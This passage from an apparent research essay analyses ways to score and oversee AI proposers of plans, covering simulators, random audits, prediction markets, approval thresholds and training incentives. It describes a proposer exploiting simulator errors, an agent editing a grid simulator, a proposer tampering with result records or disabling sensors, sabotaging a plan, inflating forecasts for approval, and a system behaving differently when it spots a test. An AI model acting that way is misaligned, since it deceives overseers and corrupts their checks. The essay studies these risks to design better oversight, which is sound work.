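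Neither method helps with a plan unlike any the company has run. A proposer writes a new plan each time, so no record contains it, whereas an online shop chooses among the same thousand products every day. The company can only describe the plan by features such as its budget, site and technology, and hope that plans with similar features have similar results. A proposer that learns which features raise the model's score can add them to a bad plan.

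### Bail and loans

Court and bank records have long had the same gap, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it makes the loan. Someone who builds a prediction model from these records therefore has these outcomes only for the people who were released or given loans.

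Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge sees something in court that the file doesn't show, releases 60 and jails 40. Six of the 60 miss their trial, and 16 of the 40 would have missed theirs if released. A model trained on the files and outcomes of the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for all 100, but 22% would miss their trial if the court released everyone. Similarly, when an engineer catches hidden flaws before approval, a proposer trained only on the outcomes of approved plans makes forecasts that are too optimistic for the plans as a whole.

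More data of the same kind doesn't help, because every new record has passed the same judge, but differences between judges can. If a court assigns cases at random and one judge releases 80 in 100 similar defendants while another releases 60, the behavior of the additional 20 shows how some of the people the stricter judge jails would have behaved.

A decision-maker could copy this by sending each plan to one of several reviewers at random, some stricter than others. No reviewer then has to approve a plan they think is bad, which avoids the main objection to random choice. But plans that even the most lenient reviewer would reject still produce no results. A proposer also gains if it can work out which reviewer it will get, or if one reviewer is lenient because they are easy to persuade. In the latter case, the results of the additional approvals will at least show how much the persuasion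 was worth.

### Running the plan in a simulator

A simulator computes a plan's consequences instead of looking for similar plans in the records. It can be a model of traffic or a production line, a copy of a computer system used to test a migration, or a language model that simulates customers. Its main advantage is that it can run every plan, including ones as dangerous as plan C.

A simulator is another way to produce *m*, so its errors go directly into the score of any plan that never runs. The decision-maker can check the simulator by recording its result before a plan runs and comparing it with the real outcome. If the simulator gives plans like B a 0.55 chance and the true chance is 0.4, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 43 real runs. This check covers only approved plans, so a simulator can pass it and still be wrong about rejected ones. For example, a factory simulator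 might never have been tested on the kind of design that engineers reject immediately.

Suppose a simulator is right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. If a proposer submits one draft worth 0.4, its expected simulated value is 0.4. If the proposer instead simulates 100 drafts, all really worth 0.4, and submits the one that scores highest, the expected simulated value is about 0.65. That draft would beat a competing plan that is really worth 0.6 and is simulated accurately. The proposer doesn't need to understand the simulator or intend to cheat, because picking the highest score favors drafts whose errors happen to raise their scores. Training a language model with simulated results as the reward searches for such errors much more thoroughly than trying 100 drafts does.

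The decision-maker can hold back a second simulator that the proposer has never used. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the winning draft's score falls back to 0.4 on the second one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example because both teams relied on the same supplier data, the draft scores about 0.53 on average. Two simulators built on the same mistaken assumption would both give 0.65.

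A proposer that also carries out plans could edit the simulator, which is worse than searching it for errors. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent edited a power grid's simulator. Keeping the simulator out of the proposer's reach prevents this, but drafts can still score well by luck.

### Results that arrive later or elsewhere

A rejected plan is sometimes tried later. Another company may run something similar, or the decision-maker may have the money for it the next year. These results are real, but they may differ from what the plan would have achieved when it was first proposed.

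The results of a similar plan elsewhere are useful to the decision-maker only if someone independent decides what counts as similar, because a proposer allowed to choose the comparison would pick a success. The other company probably also had reasons to carry out its plan, such as a better site, so its results may make the plan look better than it is, just as the court's records make defendants look better than they are.

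The drawback of delaying a trial is that conditions change. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. To forecast in March 2020 what a mandate introduced in March 2021 would do, a forecaster also has to forecast the state of the pandemic a year ahead. A plan's result a year later therefore tests a forecast of future conditions as well as the original claim.

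A random audit avoids the selection problem because nobody chooses which rejected plans to test. It differs from randomizing the decision itself when the decision-maker can carry out the chosen plan and occasionally test a rejected one alongside it, perhaps on a smaller scale.

Replication Markets applied this on a large scale to published research. In 2019, DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a program to estimate how far it could trust 3,000 publications in the social and behavioral sciences. Repeating all the studies would have been far too expensive. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon et al., 2020) describes how traders bet on whether each study's result would hold up, while other researchers repeated only about 100 studies with new data and about 150 by applying the same analysis to existing data.

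Most of these bets could never be settled, and traders might have guessed which studies would be repeated and put all their effort into those. Future programs might also use the prices to decide which studies to repeat, which would give traders a reason to manipulate the prices. The remedy was to weight payouts as Chen and colleagues proposed for decision markets. In the paper's simplest example, every study has a 5% chance of selection, so a winning bet on a selected study pays twenty times as much, and bets on the other 95% of studies pay nothing.

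Traders seem reasonably good at predicting whether a study will replicate. In four earlier projects that tested every result, markets correctly predicted 73% of 104 replications. Between 39% and 62% of results held up in such projects, so giving the same answer for every study would have been right about 60% of the time at best. But those markets always paid out, so their results don't show whether traders try as hard when only one bet in twenty counts.

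Results also took about a year to arrive, and Liu and colleagues expected the delay to discourage people. In the first round, 218 of the 508 eligible participants traded. The organizers therefore added monthly prizes based on a score that can be calculated without the results, and they report that participation rose.

Auditing AI proposals will usually be harder than repeating a study, which harms nobody and tests a claim that stays the same however long the test takes. Auditing a rejected drug plan would require running a trial, and auditing a rejected factory plan would require building the factory. A decision-maker can often audit parts of a plan instead, by checking a quoted price or testing a prototype, but proposers then have a reason to be accurate about the parts that can be checked and overoptimistic about the rest.

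### Scoring against a noisy signal

The score behind those monthly prizes compares a forecast with a stand-in for the result that is known to be wrong some of the time. Suppose an inexpensive test of a plan gives the right verdict two times in three, whether the plan would succeed or fail. With *e* as the error rate, here 1/3, the decision-maker pays

[(1 − *e*) × score if the test is right − *e* × score if the test is wrong] ÷ (1 − 2*e*).

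This is called a surrogate scoring rule. The subtraction cancels the errors on average, so a forecaster's expected score is the same as if the true result were known. The table uses the quadratic score and plan B, whose true chance of success is 0.4.

| Forecast for B | Score if the test says success | Score if the test says failure | Average with an honest test | Average if B's text sways the test |
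| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The fourth column matches the average scores that B's proposer would get if B always ran. Even though B doesn't have to run, an honest claim still scores 0.09 higher than a claim of 0.7. The scores are noisier than if B always ran, so that gap takes about 400 decisions to reach twice its standard error, instead of about 45. It would take about 930 if B ran 5% of the time with weighted scores.

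The last column shows what happens if the "test" is a reviewer who reads the plan, and B's text persuades the reviewer to predict success two times in three whether or not B would work. The payment formula still assumes the old error rates, so it treats B like a plan certain to succeed, and the proposer's best forecast is then 1. The method therefore needs a signal that the proposer's writing can't affect, such as a laboratory measurement, and error rates that are the same for every proposer's plans.

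Liu and colleagues had no such measurement, so they estimated the stand-in result and its error rates from everyone's forecasts on many questions. Under some assumptions, the estimation error shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows. As a check, they compared the combined survey answers with the market prices and found a strong correlation. This is mildly encouraging, but the correlation would also appear if surveys and markets drew on people with the same wrong ideas.

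*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) asks forecasters to predict the decision-maker's private signal about a plan instead of the plan's result. If the signal is right two times in three, a forecaster who thinks plan B has a 0.4 chance of success should give a positive signal a probability of 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.47. The decision-maker then combines its signal with the final forecast and runs whichever plan looks best. Because forecasts are scored only against the signal, a forecaster gains nothing by changing the decision, and the decision-maker never has to run a plan that it thinks is worse.

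A decision-maker without a signal can get one from someone else. One adviser could receive a share of the result, which gives it a reason to report its own signal truthfully, and the other forecasters would predict that report. Another method, known as peer prediction, rewards two people when the signals they report agree. The reward has to be adjusted using their answers on many earlier tasks, because otherwise they could earn it by giving the same answer every time. In both methods, whoever supplies the signal must not collude with the forecasters.

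Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version in which the decision-maker has its own signal. In their simulation, three learning agents and a decision-maker each got a signal about one of two options, and each signal was correct two-thirds of the time. After about 5 million steps, the decision-maker chose as well as an ideal observer who saw every signal. The agents were as simple as those in the earlier urn experiments, and no humans took part. The decision-maker learned to interpret the forecasts from the results of the options it chose, so the method still needs results, but it doesn't require deliberately carrying out bad plans.

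The hard part of scoring proposers is again choosing where the signal comes from. If the decision-maker judges plans by reading them, a proposer can earn a good score by writing a plan that impresses the decision-maker and correctly predicting that it will.

### A market that settles itself

Ordinary markets can't settle bets on counterfactual questions or on the distant future. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) discusses markets that settle such bets using something internal to the market. The crudest version pays traders according to the closing price. This doesn't reward accuracy, because a trader who expects everyone else to overrate a plan should overrate it too.

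*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares a market that settles on its own prices to a bubble in an asset with no fundamental value. It also warns against citing one replication market as evidence that such markets work. That market predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, and its organizers settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking so long. But the traders had expected real results when they placed their bets, so their accuracy isn't evidence of how well a market would predict if everyone knew it would settle on its own prices.

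*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that scores forecasters without observing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and revise the shared one. After each report, the market has a small chance of closing, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. The market scores everyone else as in Hanson's logarithmic market, but uses the final forecast in place of the outcome.

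Suppose a forecaster raises the chance for plan A from 0.5 to 0.6, and the final forecast is also 0.6. With Hanson's *b* at $100, the payment is

$100 × [0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5)] = $2.01.

That is what the same trade earns on average in Hanson's market if A's true chance is 0.6. If the forecaster instead claims 0.9 and everyone who follows believes it, the final forecast is 0.9 and the forecaster receives $36.81, the average payment for discovering a plan with a true chance of 0.9. So when nobody later has independent information, a forecaster earns as much by convincing people that a plan is excellent as by finding an excellent plan.

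The design therefore depends on later forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if enough of them have independent information, a false report has too little influence on the final forecast to be worthwhile. If each forecaster's private signal is right two times in three, a false report is guaranteed to shift the expected final forecast by at most 1 percentage point once 62 others have reported. If each signal is right nine times in ten, 11 others are enough for the same guarantee. Fewer might be enough in practice.

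Honesty is then an equilibrium, although there are others. If everyone ignores their information and gives the same forecast, they all earn zero, so that outcome is less attractive than honesty.

The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have signals that are independent given the truth. AI forecasters are most likely to break the last assumption, because 62 copies of one model that are misled by the same argument provide little more information than one forecaster. The final forecast then repeats their error, and each copy is rewarded for it.

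Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using these markets for group decisions and worried about the other assumptions too. In their example, two groups have different basic beliefs about how the world works. If the market closes on a member of one group, everyone in the other group is paid according to a view they reject, so honest reporting is probably not an equilibrium. They also note that in a market with anonymous accounts, one trader can make several of the last trades, in which case the final forecast lacks the independent information that the proof requires. The assumption that traders don't care about the decision is doubtful for anyone who has submitted a plan.

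Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment with their design and call testing it the most important next step. They describe the evidence on related methods as limited and mixed.

### Predicting what the other team will say

Reciprocal scoring is simpler and has better evidence. It splits forecasters with strong track records into two teams and rewards each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters can't see the other team's forecasts, so their best guess at the median of a careful, well-informed team is usually their own careful estimate.

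That reasoning holds only if at least some people do the research. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who win a prize only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all win by saying zero, without doing any research. But if everyone knows that one of them will do the research regardless, and that research leads everyone who does it to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win.

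The first of two studies tested whether reciprocal scoring reduces accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten things for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win a prize for the best scores against the real results. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, could win one for coming closest to the forecasts of an expert panel. A control group's prizes were drawn at random. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the first group (−0.51 against −0.61).

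This is good evidence that people will work about as hard to agree with experts as to be accurate. However, the experts were scored on the real results, whereas a decision-maker's scores for rejected plans can't be checked against real results.

The second study was closer to a choice among plans. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first with no new policy and then under each of 13 policies or policy combinations. The forecasters were to assume that the government would introduce each policy immediately and that nothing else would change. This assumption avoids the selection bias of conditional markets, which could make a mask mandate appear to increase deaths.

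The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The forecasters expected the largest reduction, over 40,000 deaths, from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. They expected the smallest reduction from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

It is harder to judge how good the ranking was. Later research partly supports it, for example by finding that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the policy in their question was stricter than most real orders. Only the forecast of deaths with no new policy could be checked directly, and it was too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021, the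 median forecast was about 110,000, and the total had reached 317,000 by the end of September. Both teams had read many of the same epidemiological models, so we would expect a high correlation between them whether the models were right or wrong.

In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference at about 15%.

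Private information is a serious problem if proposers take part. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to leave it out of the forecast, because the other team's median won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But a proposer usually has information about its own plan that no outsider could find. Reciprocal scoring would reward it for predicting the outsiders' opinion of the plan, which its own writing influences. It would be more sensible to have independent forecasters score the plan without the proposer, and to reward the proposer based on their median. The proposer would then have the same incentive to persuade as under MONA's approval.

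### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | How a persuasive proposer could distort it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records of past plans | Past plans resemble the new one | Keeping records with the chance of each choice | Add features that past successes had |
| Simulator | The simulator is accurate for rejected plans too | Building it and checking it against real runs | Submit the draft that its errors favor |
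| Random audit | Nobody can predict which plans will be audited | Running some rejected plans, and noisy scores | Hide claims where audits can't reach |
| Noisy signal | Error rates are known and equal across plans | A test of every plan, and noisy scores | Influence whoever produces the signal |
| Self-resolving market | Many later forecasters with independent information | Fees for a long line of forecasters | Convince everyone who comes later |
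| Reciprocal scoring | Some forecasters are known to do careful work | Two skilled teams | Give both teams the same misleading argument |

Only the audit involves seeing what a rejected plan does, and it is also the only method that a good argument can't defeat, as long as the test covers the whole plan. It can be combined with any of the others by borrowing the doubly robust formula. The decision-maker gives every plan a cheap score, such as one based on a simulator or a reviewer's verdict. It then audits a random share φ of the plans and adds

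(true score − cheap score) ÷ φ

to the scores of those it audited. The average is always the true score, however wrong the cheap one is. In the case of the swayed reviewer, the cheap score gives B's proposer 0.91 for claiming 0.7 and 0.64 for honesty. With random audits of 5% of plans, the averages return to 0.67 and 0.76, so swaying the reviewer no longer earns anything.

The estimated score available without an audit still affects how noisy the rewards are. When this estimate was a constant, the lowest variance for an honest forecast of B at a 5% audit rate was 0.19. Predicting the score from a signal that is right 95% of the time lowers the variance to about 0.05, but a signal that is right two times in three lowers it only to 0.17. A decision-maker with a good simulator can therefore learn much more from the same number of audits.

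Plans that are too dangerous to audit keep their uncorrected scores from a simulator or a panel. The decision-maker should probably treat a high score for such a plan as a reason to look for the error, especially if the proposer had many attempts at producing it.

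## Proposers that care about more than their score

A random audit removes the reward for swaying a reviewer only if the proposer has nothing to gain but its score. A consultant who recommends a factory may also want the contract to build it, and an official who drafts a policy may want it enacted regardless of how well the forecast of its results scores. An AI proposer can have an outside interest because developers also reward it for being approved, or because earlier training left it with goals that the score doesn't measure.

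### The mayor's weather forecaster

Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* works out how to pay an expert who has a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the town park if rain is unlikely and in a rented banquet hall if it is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets some satisfaction, or a small kickback, if the mayor rents it.

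Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, pays the forecaster by the quadratic score, and the rental is worth 0.09 of score to the forecaster. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 expects a score of 0.76 from reporting 0.4. Reporting 0.5 lowers the expected score by only 0.01 and secures the rental, for a total of 0.84. Any forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.5 gains by reporting 0.5. The forecaster's total payoff is therefore not proper, even though the quadratic score still rewards accuracy.

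Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus whatever the resulting decision is worth to the expert. In the example, the mayor pays the quadratic score and deducts 0.09 if the ceremony takes place in the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's benefit from the rental and leaves the ordinary score, so honest forecasting is again the best strategy. If the owner pays the kickback only when it rains, the mayor deducts it only then. Boutilier calls such payments compensation rules and proves that every payment that keeps an expert with a known interest honest has this form.

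The name best fits the version in which the mayor pays the forecaster 0.09 when the ceremony is in the park and nothing when it is in the hall. The forecaster then ends up with 0.09 either way, so they have no reason to lie, but no reason to be accurate either.

An expert with a large stake may refuse to take part. If the rental is worth 2 instead of 0.09, a forecaster who honestly reports a 0.6 chance of rain expects a payment of 0.76 − 2 = −1.24. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall even without a forecast would do better to refuse. To make taking part worthwhile whatever the forecaster expects, the mayor would have to add 1.25 to every payment. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests agree with the decision-maker's or are small compared with what the decision is worth, or employees who can be required to forecast. A developer can require a forecast from its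 own model, so refusal is mainly a problem with people and with companies that sell agents.

### What the decision-maker has to know

To calculate the deduction, the decision-maker needs to know what each decision is worth to the expert under each possible result, in the same units as the score. It can keep its decision rule secret, announcing only the score and a promise to deduct whatever its decision turns out to be worth to the expert. Without the deduction, keeping the rule secret weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

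Decision-makers usually know an expert's interests only roughly. Boutilier shows that if every value lies within a known range of width δ, an expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the decision-maker takes all its estimates from the same point in their ranges, such as the midpoint. Under the quadratic score, an expert who can gain at most δ will misreport by at most √δ, which is 0.1 if the ranges are 0.01 wide.

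That can change the mayor's decision only if the true chance of rain is within 0.1 of the threshold, where the two venues are almost equally good. So when an interest is small, knowing it roughly is enough to prevent large losses. Boutilier also suggests using a score that punishes errors more heavily near the thresholds where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

Asking experts to state their interests along with their forecasts probably won't work. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that, in general, no payment can get experts to report both honestly if the decision-maker then takes the option that looks best. The decision-maker could instead choose partly at random, or exclude the options in which the expert has the most at stake.

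The mayor sees the weather wherever the ceremony takes place, but the deduction also works when the decision-maker sees only the chosen plan's result, if it is combined with Chen and colleagues' random choice and weighted scores. If a plan runs with probability φ, approval adds φ × 0.09 on average and the deduction removes the same amount.

### A bar at 0.8

A deduction isn't always possible, because an AI agent has no money to pay it from, and the team that approves plans may not control the reward that trained the agent. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a decision-maker who can only choose which reports to approve. The proposer is then rewarded both for the accuracy of its report, through a proper score, and for winning approval.

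In their model, a proposer knows its plan's chance of success and gains a fixed amount if the plan is approved. The decision-maker wants to approve every plan above some threshold and none below it. Forecasts stay honest only if approval doesn't depend on them, so the rule that is best for the decision-maker itself causes proposers to inflate their forecasts. Under the quadratic score, letting the chance of approval rise linearly with the forecast shifts nearly every forecast up by the same amount. The decision-maker could subtract that amount, but the rule would still approve some bad plans and reject some good ones.

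Lovén and Tarkoma propose raising the approval threshold to offset the inflation they expect. Suppose plans with a chance of success above 0.5 deserve approval, and a proposer values approval as much as 0.09 of quadratic score. The threshold should then be the forecast at which a proposer whose plan has a 0.5 chance would lose exactly 0.09 by exaggerating. Since (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, the threshold is 0.8, which they call the reserve report.

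| True chance of success | Score lost by reaching the bar | Net gain from reaching it | Forecast | Approved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.5 or 0.8 | Either |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 | Yes |

The bar sorts the plans perfectly even though many of the forecasts are false. If the decision-maker had set the bar at 0.5, every proposer with a plan above 0.2 would have cleared it. The right bar also doesn't depend on how many good and bad plans there are, which the decision-maker may not know.

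The rule could approve the same plans without a sharp cutoff by raising the chance of approval gradually, from 0 at a forecast of 0.5 to 1 at a forecast of 0.8, following (forecast − 0.5)² ÷ 0.09. However, Lovén and Tarkoma's result means that in this example the rule must be free to raise the chance of approval by as much as about 6.7 percentage points for each percentage point of forecast. A slightly lower limit does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

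The bar is less useful for choosing between rival plans. Every plan with a true chance between 0.5 and 0.8 comes with a forecast of exactly 0.8, so plan A at 0.6 looks the same as a rival at 0.75. This doesn't matter if the decision-maker can fund both, but if it can fund only one, the forecasts don't show which is better. Lovén and Tarkoma similarly distinguish a gate that uses a forecast once and discards it from cases in which someone else relies on it, such as a doctor reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium.

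The decision-maker also has to know how much the proposer values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is really worth 0.16, a proposer with a 0.4 plan can claim 0.8 without a net loss. If it is worth only 0.04, proposers with plans between 0.5 and 0.6 report honestly and are rejected. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that this value comes from the agent's training and that the overseer doesn't choose it.

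### When rejected plans earn no score

The model scores every forecast, including those for plans the decision-maker rejects. The proposer with the 0.4 plan stays honest partly because its honest forecast still earns 0.76 on average. In practice, a rejected plan has no result to score.

If rejected plans earn 0, whether the bar still works depends on a constant in the score that previously had no effect on incentives. The table shows a proposer's average total from claiming 0.8, including the 0.09 for approval, under three ways of scoring approved plans.

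| True chance of success | 1 − (forecast − result)² | −(forecast − result)² | Improvement on a flat guess of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

With the usual quadratic score, approval always scores higher than the 0 given for rejection, so every proposer claims at least 0.8, however bad its plan is. If the score is only a penalty, some proposers with good plans claim less than 0.8 to avoid it, and only those whose plans have a chance of success above 0.9 seek approval.

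The last column uses the reward (result − 0.5)² − (result − forecast)², the earlier remedy for proposers that inflate forecasts to clear a bar. With the bar at 0.8, this reward sorts plans perfectly again, because a proposer gains from claiming 0.8 only if the plan's expected result is above 0.5.

As before, the decision-maker doesn't learn how bad the rejected plans are. The proposer must also be able to bear losses. If it claims 0.8, it loses 0.39 if the plan fails and gains 0.21 if it succeeds. If the decision-maker can't collect the 0.39, the proposer with the 0.4 plan expects 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.174 from approval, so it inflates its claim. As with shares, this is mainly a problem with companies that sell agents, not with a model in training.

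If the decision-maker also deducts 0.09 from every approved proposer's score, it can lower the bar to 0.5, and forecasts above the bar are honest. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that in their setting, every payment that keeps reports honest is a proper score minus the exact value of approval. They add that the honest forecasts have no value to a decision-maker who only has to accept or reject each plan. The forecasts would be very valuable to one who has to rank rival plans.

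### Interests that no score can outweigh

The approval threshold works only if a proposer with a borderline plan loses more expected score by claiming certain success than approval is worth to it. Under the quadratic score with a threshold of 0.5, that loss is 0.25. If approval is worth 1, even a proposer whose plan is certain to fail doesn't lose overall by claiming certain success.

If the interest has a fixed size, the decision-maker can multiply the score by ten, which makes approval worth only a tenth as much in comparison and puts the bar at about 0.82. If it can't change the score, it can approve only claims of certain success, and only a quarter of the time. The chance of approval is then worth 0.25, so proposers with plans below 0.5 stay out, but three-quarters of the good plans never run. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that rejects all the bad plans does better.

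The logarithmic score always allows a working bar, because its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. If approval is worth 1, the bar is about 0.965. If approval is worth 5, the bar is about 0.99999, and the decision-maker has to trust that a proposer can distinguish a forecast of 0.99999 from one of 0.9999. Developers who limit rewards to a fixed range also limit the penalty, so they lose the guarantee that a working bar exists.

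Larger scores don't help if the proposer's interest in approval grows with them. Suppose approval lets a proposer edit the record of its plan's result. It can then claim that success is certain, record a success and score 1, when honesty would have earned about 0.76. Multiplying all scores by ten raises the gain from cheating from about 0.24 to about 2.4. Della Penna's larger payments failed to repair a badly compromised evaluator for the same reason.

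Some people would also pay any fine to see a policy enacted, so no finite score would deter them. With either kind of interest, the decision-maker has to change which plans it considers instead of how it scores them. It could refuse any plan that gives the proposer access to its own records or supervision, if someone notices the access.

### Forecasters who can change the result

Even a forecaster that cares only about its score may have an incentive to make a plan fail. Suppose plan B is certain to run and its forecaster honestly reports a 0.4 probability of success. Its quadratic score is 0.64 if B succeeds and 0.84 if B fails. If it can sabotage the plan without being caught, it can forecast 0, make B fail and score 1 instead of an expected 0.76.

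Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied this problem in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009). In their setting, experts can act to change the probabilities after giving their forecasts. They call a scoring rule principal-aligned if it never rewards actions that are bad for the principal. For a plan that can only succeed or fail, the rule must pay at least as much after a success as after a failure, whatever the forecast.

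Adding 1 to the quadratic score after a success achieves this, in effect by giving the forecaster a share in the result. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honest reporting still gives the best expected score. The forecaster for B now averages 1.16 if it honestly reports 0.4, and still earns 1 for sabotage. If it can raise B's chance of success to 0.5 and reports that honestly, it averages 1.25. With the bonus, the formula equals 1 plus the score that made Othman and Sandholm's single expert want the best plan.

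The bonus gets expensive when several forecasters revise a shared forecast. A forecaster who lowers the forecast from 0.7 to 0.4 earns the difference between the two scores, which is −0.27 if the plan succeeds and 0.33 if it fails. A bonus added to both scores cancels out, so the decision-maker has to give each forecaster a separate share. According to Boutilier, work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo found that every expert who can affect the outcome needs its own compensation. Boutilier reaches a similar conclusion about experts who care which decision follows, even if they all have the same interest. The total subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts.

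A forecaster who reports several times also has reason to hold back information, because doing so can raise its own later score. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, describes an expert who gets a private clue about a figure on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public gets one on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees one that is too high and one that is too low can work out the exact figure. If the expert reveals Sunday's clue, the public has a 50% chance of working out the figure on Monday. Keeping it secret gives the expert a 75% chance of being able to announce the exact figure on Tuesday and collect most of the reward. The expert therefore does better by not telling the truth on Sunday, even though each forecast earns a proper score.

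Ban proposes paying less for later forecasts, which restores honest and prompt reports under fairly mild conditions if the payments fall steeply enough. This doesn't work when, once the result is known, the clues exactly determine one another, as they do in this example. For an AI proposer that revises its plan over several rounds, developers can more simply train each report only on its own score, as MONA does with the steps of a task, so that the proposer gains nothing by saving information for a later round.

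### Paying a proposer and training one

Compensation rules and the bar at 0.8 are based on the assumption that a proposer has fixed interests and weighs them against its score. This describes a consultant fairly well, but a model in training may not value its score.

An outside interest is easiest to deal with when developers put it into the reward themselves. If the reward is the quadratic score plus a 0.09 bonus for approval, they know the exact value of approval and can remove the bonus. Even reducing it to 0.01 would lower the right bar from 0.8 to 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma treat the weight on being permitted to act as something developers can choose.

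Deducting a proposer's interest in approval during training does harm if that interest isn't part of the reward. Suppose a model already tends to push for approval because of earlier training, and developers respond by training it on the quadratic score minus 0.09 for each approved plan, with an approval threshold of 0.5. Training responds only to the reward. Forecasting slightly below 0.5 for a plan that merits 0.6 lowers the score by about 0.01 but avoids the 0.09 deduction, so training favors understating good plans. The proper score without the deduction would have been correct, because it penalizes inflated forecasts whatever their cause, as long as training includes enough cases in which the model inflates.

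Training also has to produce honest forecasts when there is no longer any reward. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, contrast this case with a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders reveal what the object is worth to them because the auctioneer actually gives it to the winner. A deployed model usually gets nothing for an honest answer, so its honesty depends on what it learned to do in training.

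They prove that training based only on a model's behavior can't guarantee an honest model, meaning one that gives the answer it considers most likely to be true. Suppose evaluators judge every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. A model that reports what is true and a model that reports what the evaluators would believe then give the same answers in training and earn the same reward. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable model over another, it may produce either. If the evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, the result is worse, because every fully capable model then learns to report what they would believe.

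The same ambiguity can arise with a proposer trained on realized results. The score depends on the recorded result, so training can't distinguish a proposer that forecasts what will happen from one that forecasts what will be recorded. Their forecasts agree when the records are accurate, but differ for a plan that disables the sensors that would have recorded an accident. The second proposer would honestly expect a clean record and forecast a high chance of success.

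A more general result in the same paper is that if two goals call for the same behavior throughout training, a method that doesn't distinguish between them may produce a model that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. A proposer could therefore come to seek approval without ever being rewarded for it, if the behavior that scored best in training always won approval too.

These proofs show what could happen, but they don't measure how likely it is. Real training methods favor some models over others, and if they favored honest ones, the theorem wouldn't apply. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to give feedback that doesn't rely on behavior alone. Their formal model is also limited to single answers such as "the sun is shining" instead of probabilities, and it assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the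 same variables.

Developers could use plans with known odds to test whether a proposer cares about approval beyond what its score rewards. Suppose a proposer is told that a plan has a 0.4 chance of success, and that the decision-maker will approve it if the forecast reaches a stated bar. A proposer that responds only to the quadratic score reports 0.4 wherever the bar is. One that values approval at 0.09 points will raise its forecast to meet any bar up to 0.7, because overstating the odds by 0.3 lowers its expected score by 0.09. If the bar is higher, it reports 0.4. Developers could therefore calculate how much a proposer values approval from the highest bar it inflates its forecast to meet. They could repeat the test with plans that offer different things, such as a larger budget or control over the proposer's own records, to see which ones it will sacrifice score to get. A system that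 can tell these tests from real decisions could still report 0.4 in every test.

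## Whether outcome rewards favor quick and measurable results

An outcome reward can only count effects that someone measures before the reward is due. If a plan's benefits come late or are hard to measure, a proposer that cares only about its score will learn to favor other plans, even if it can't tamper with the score and every score is accurate.

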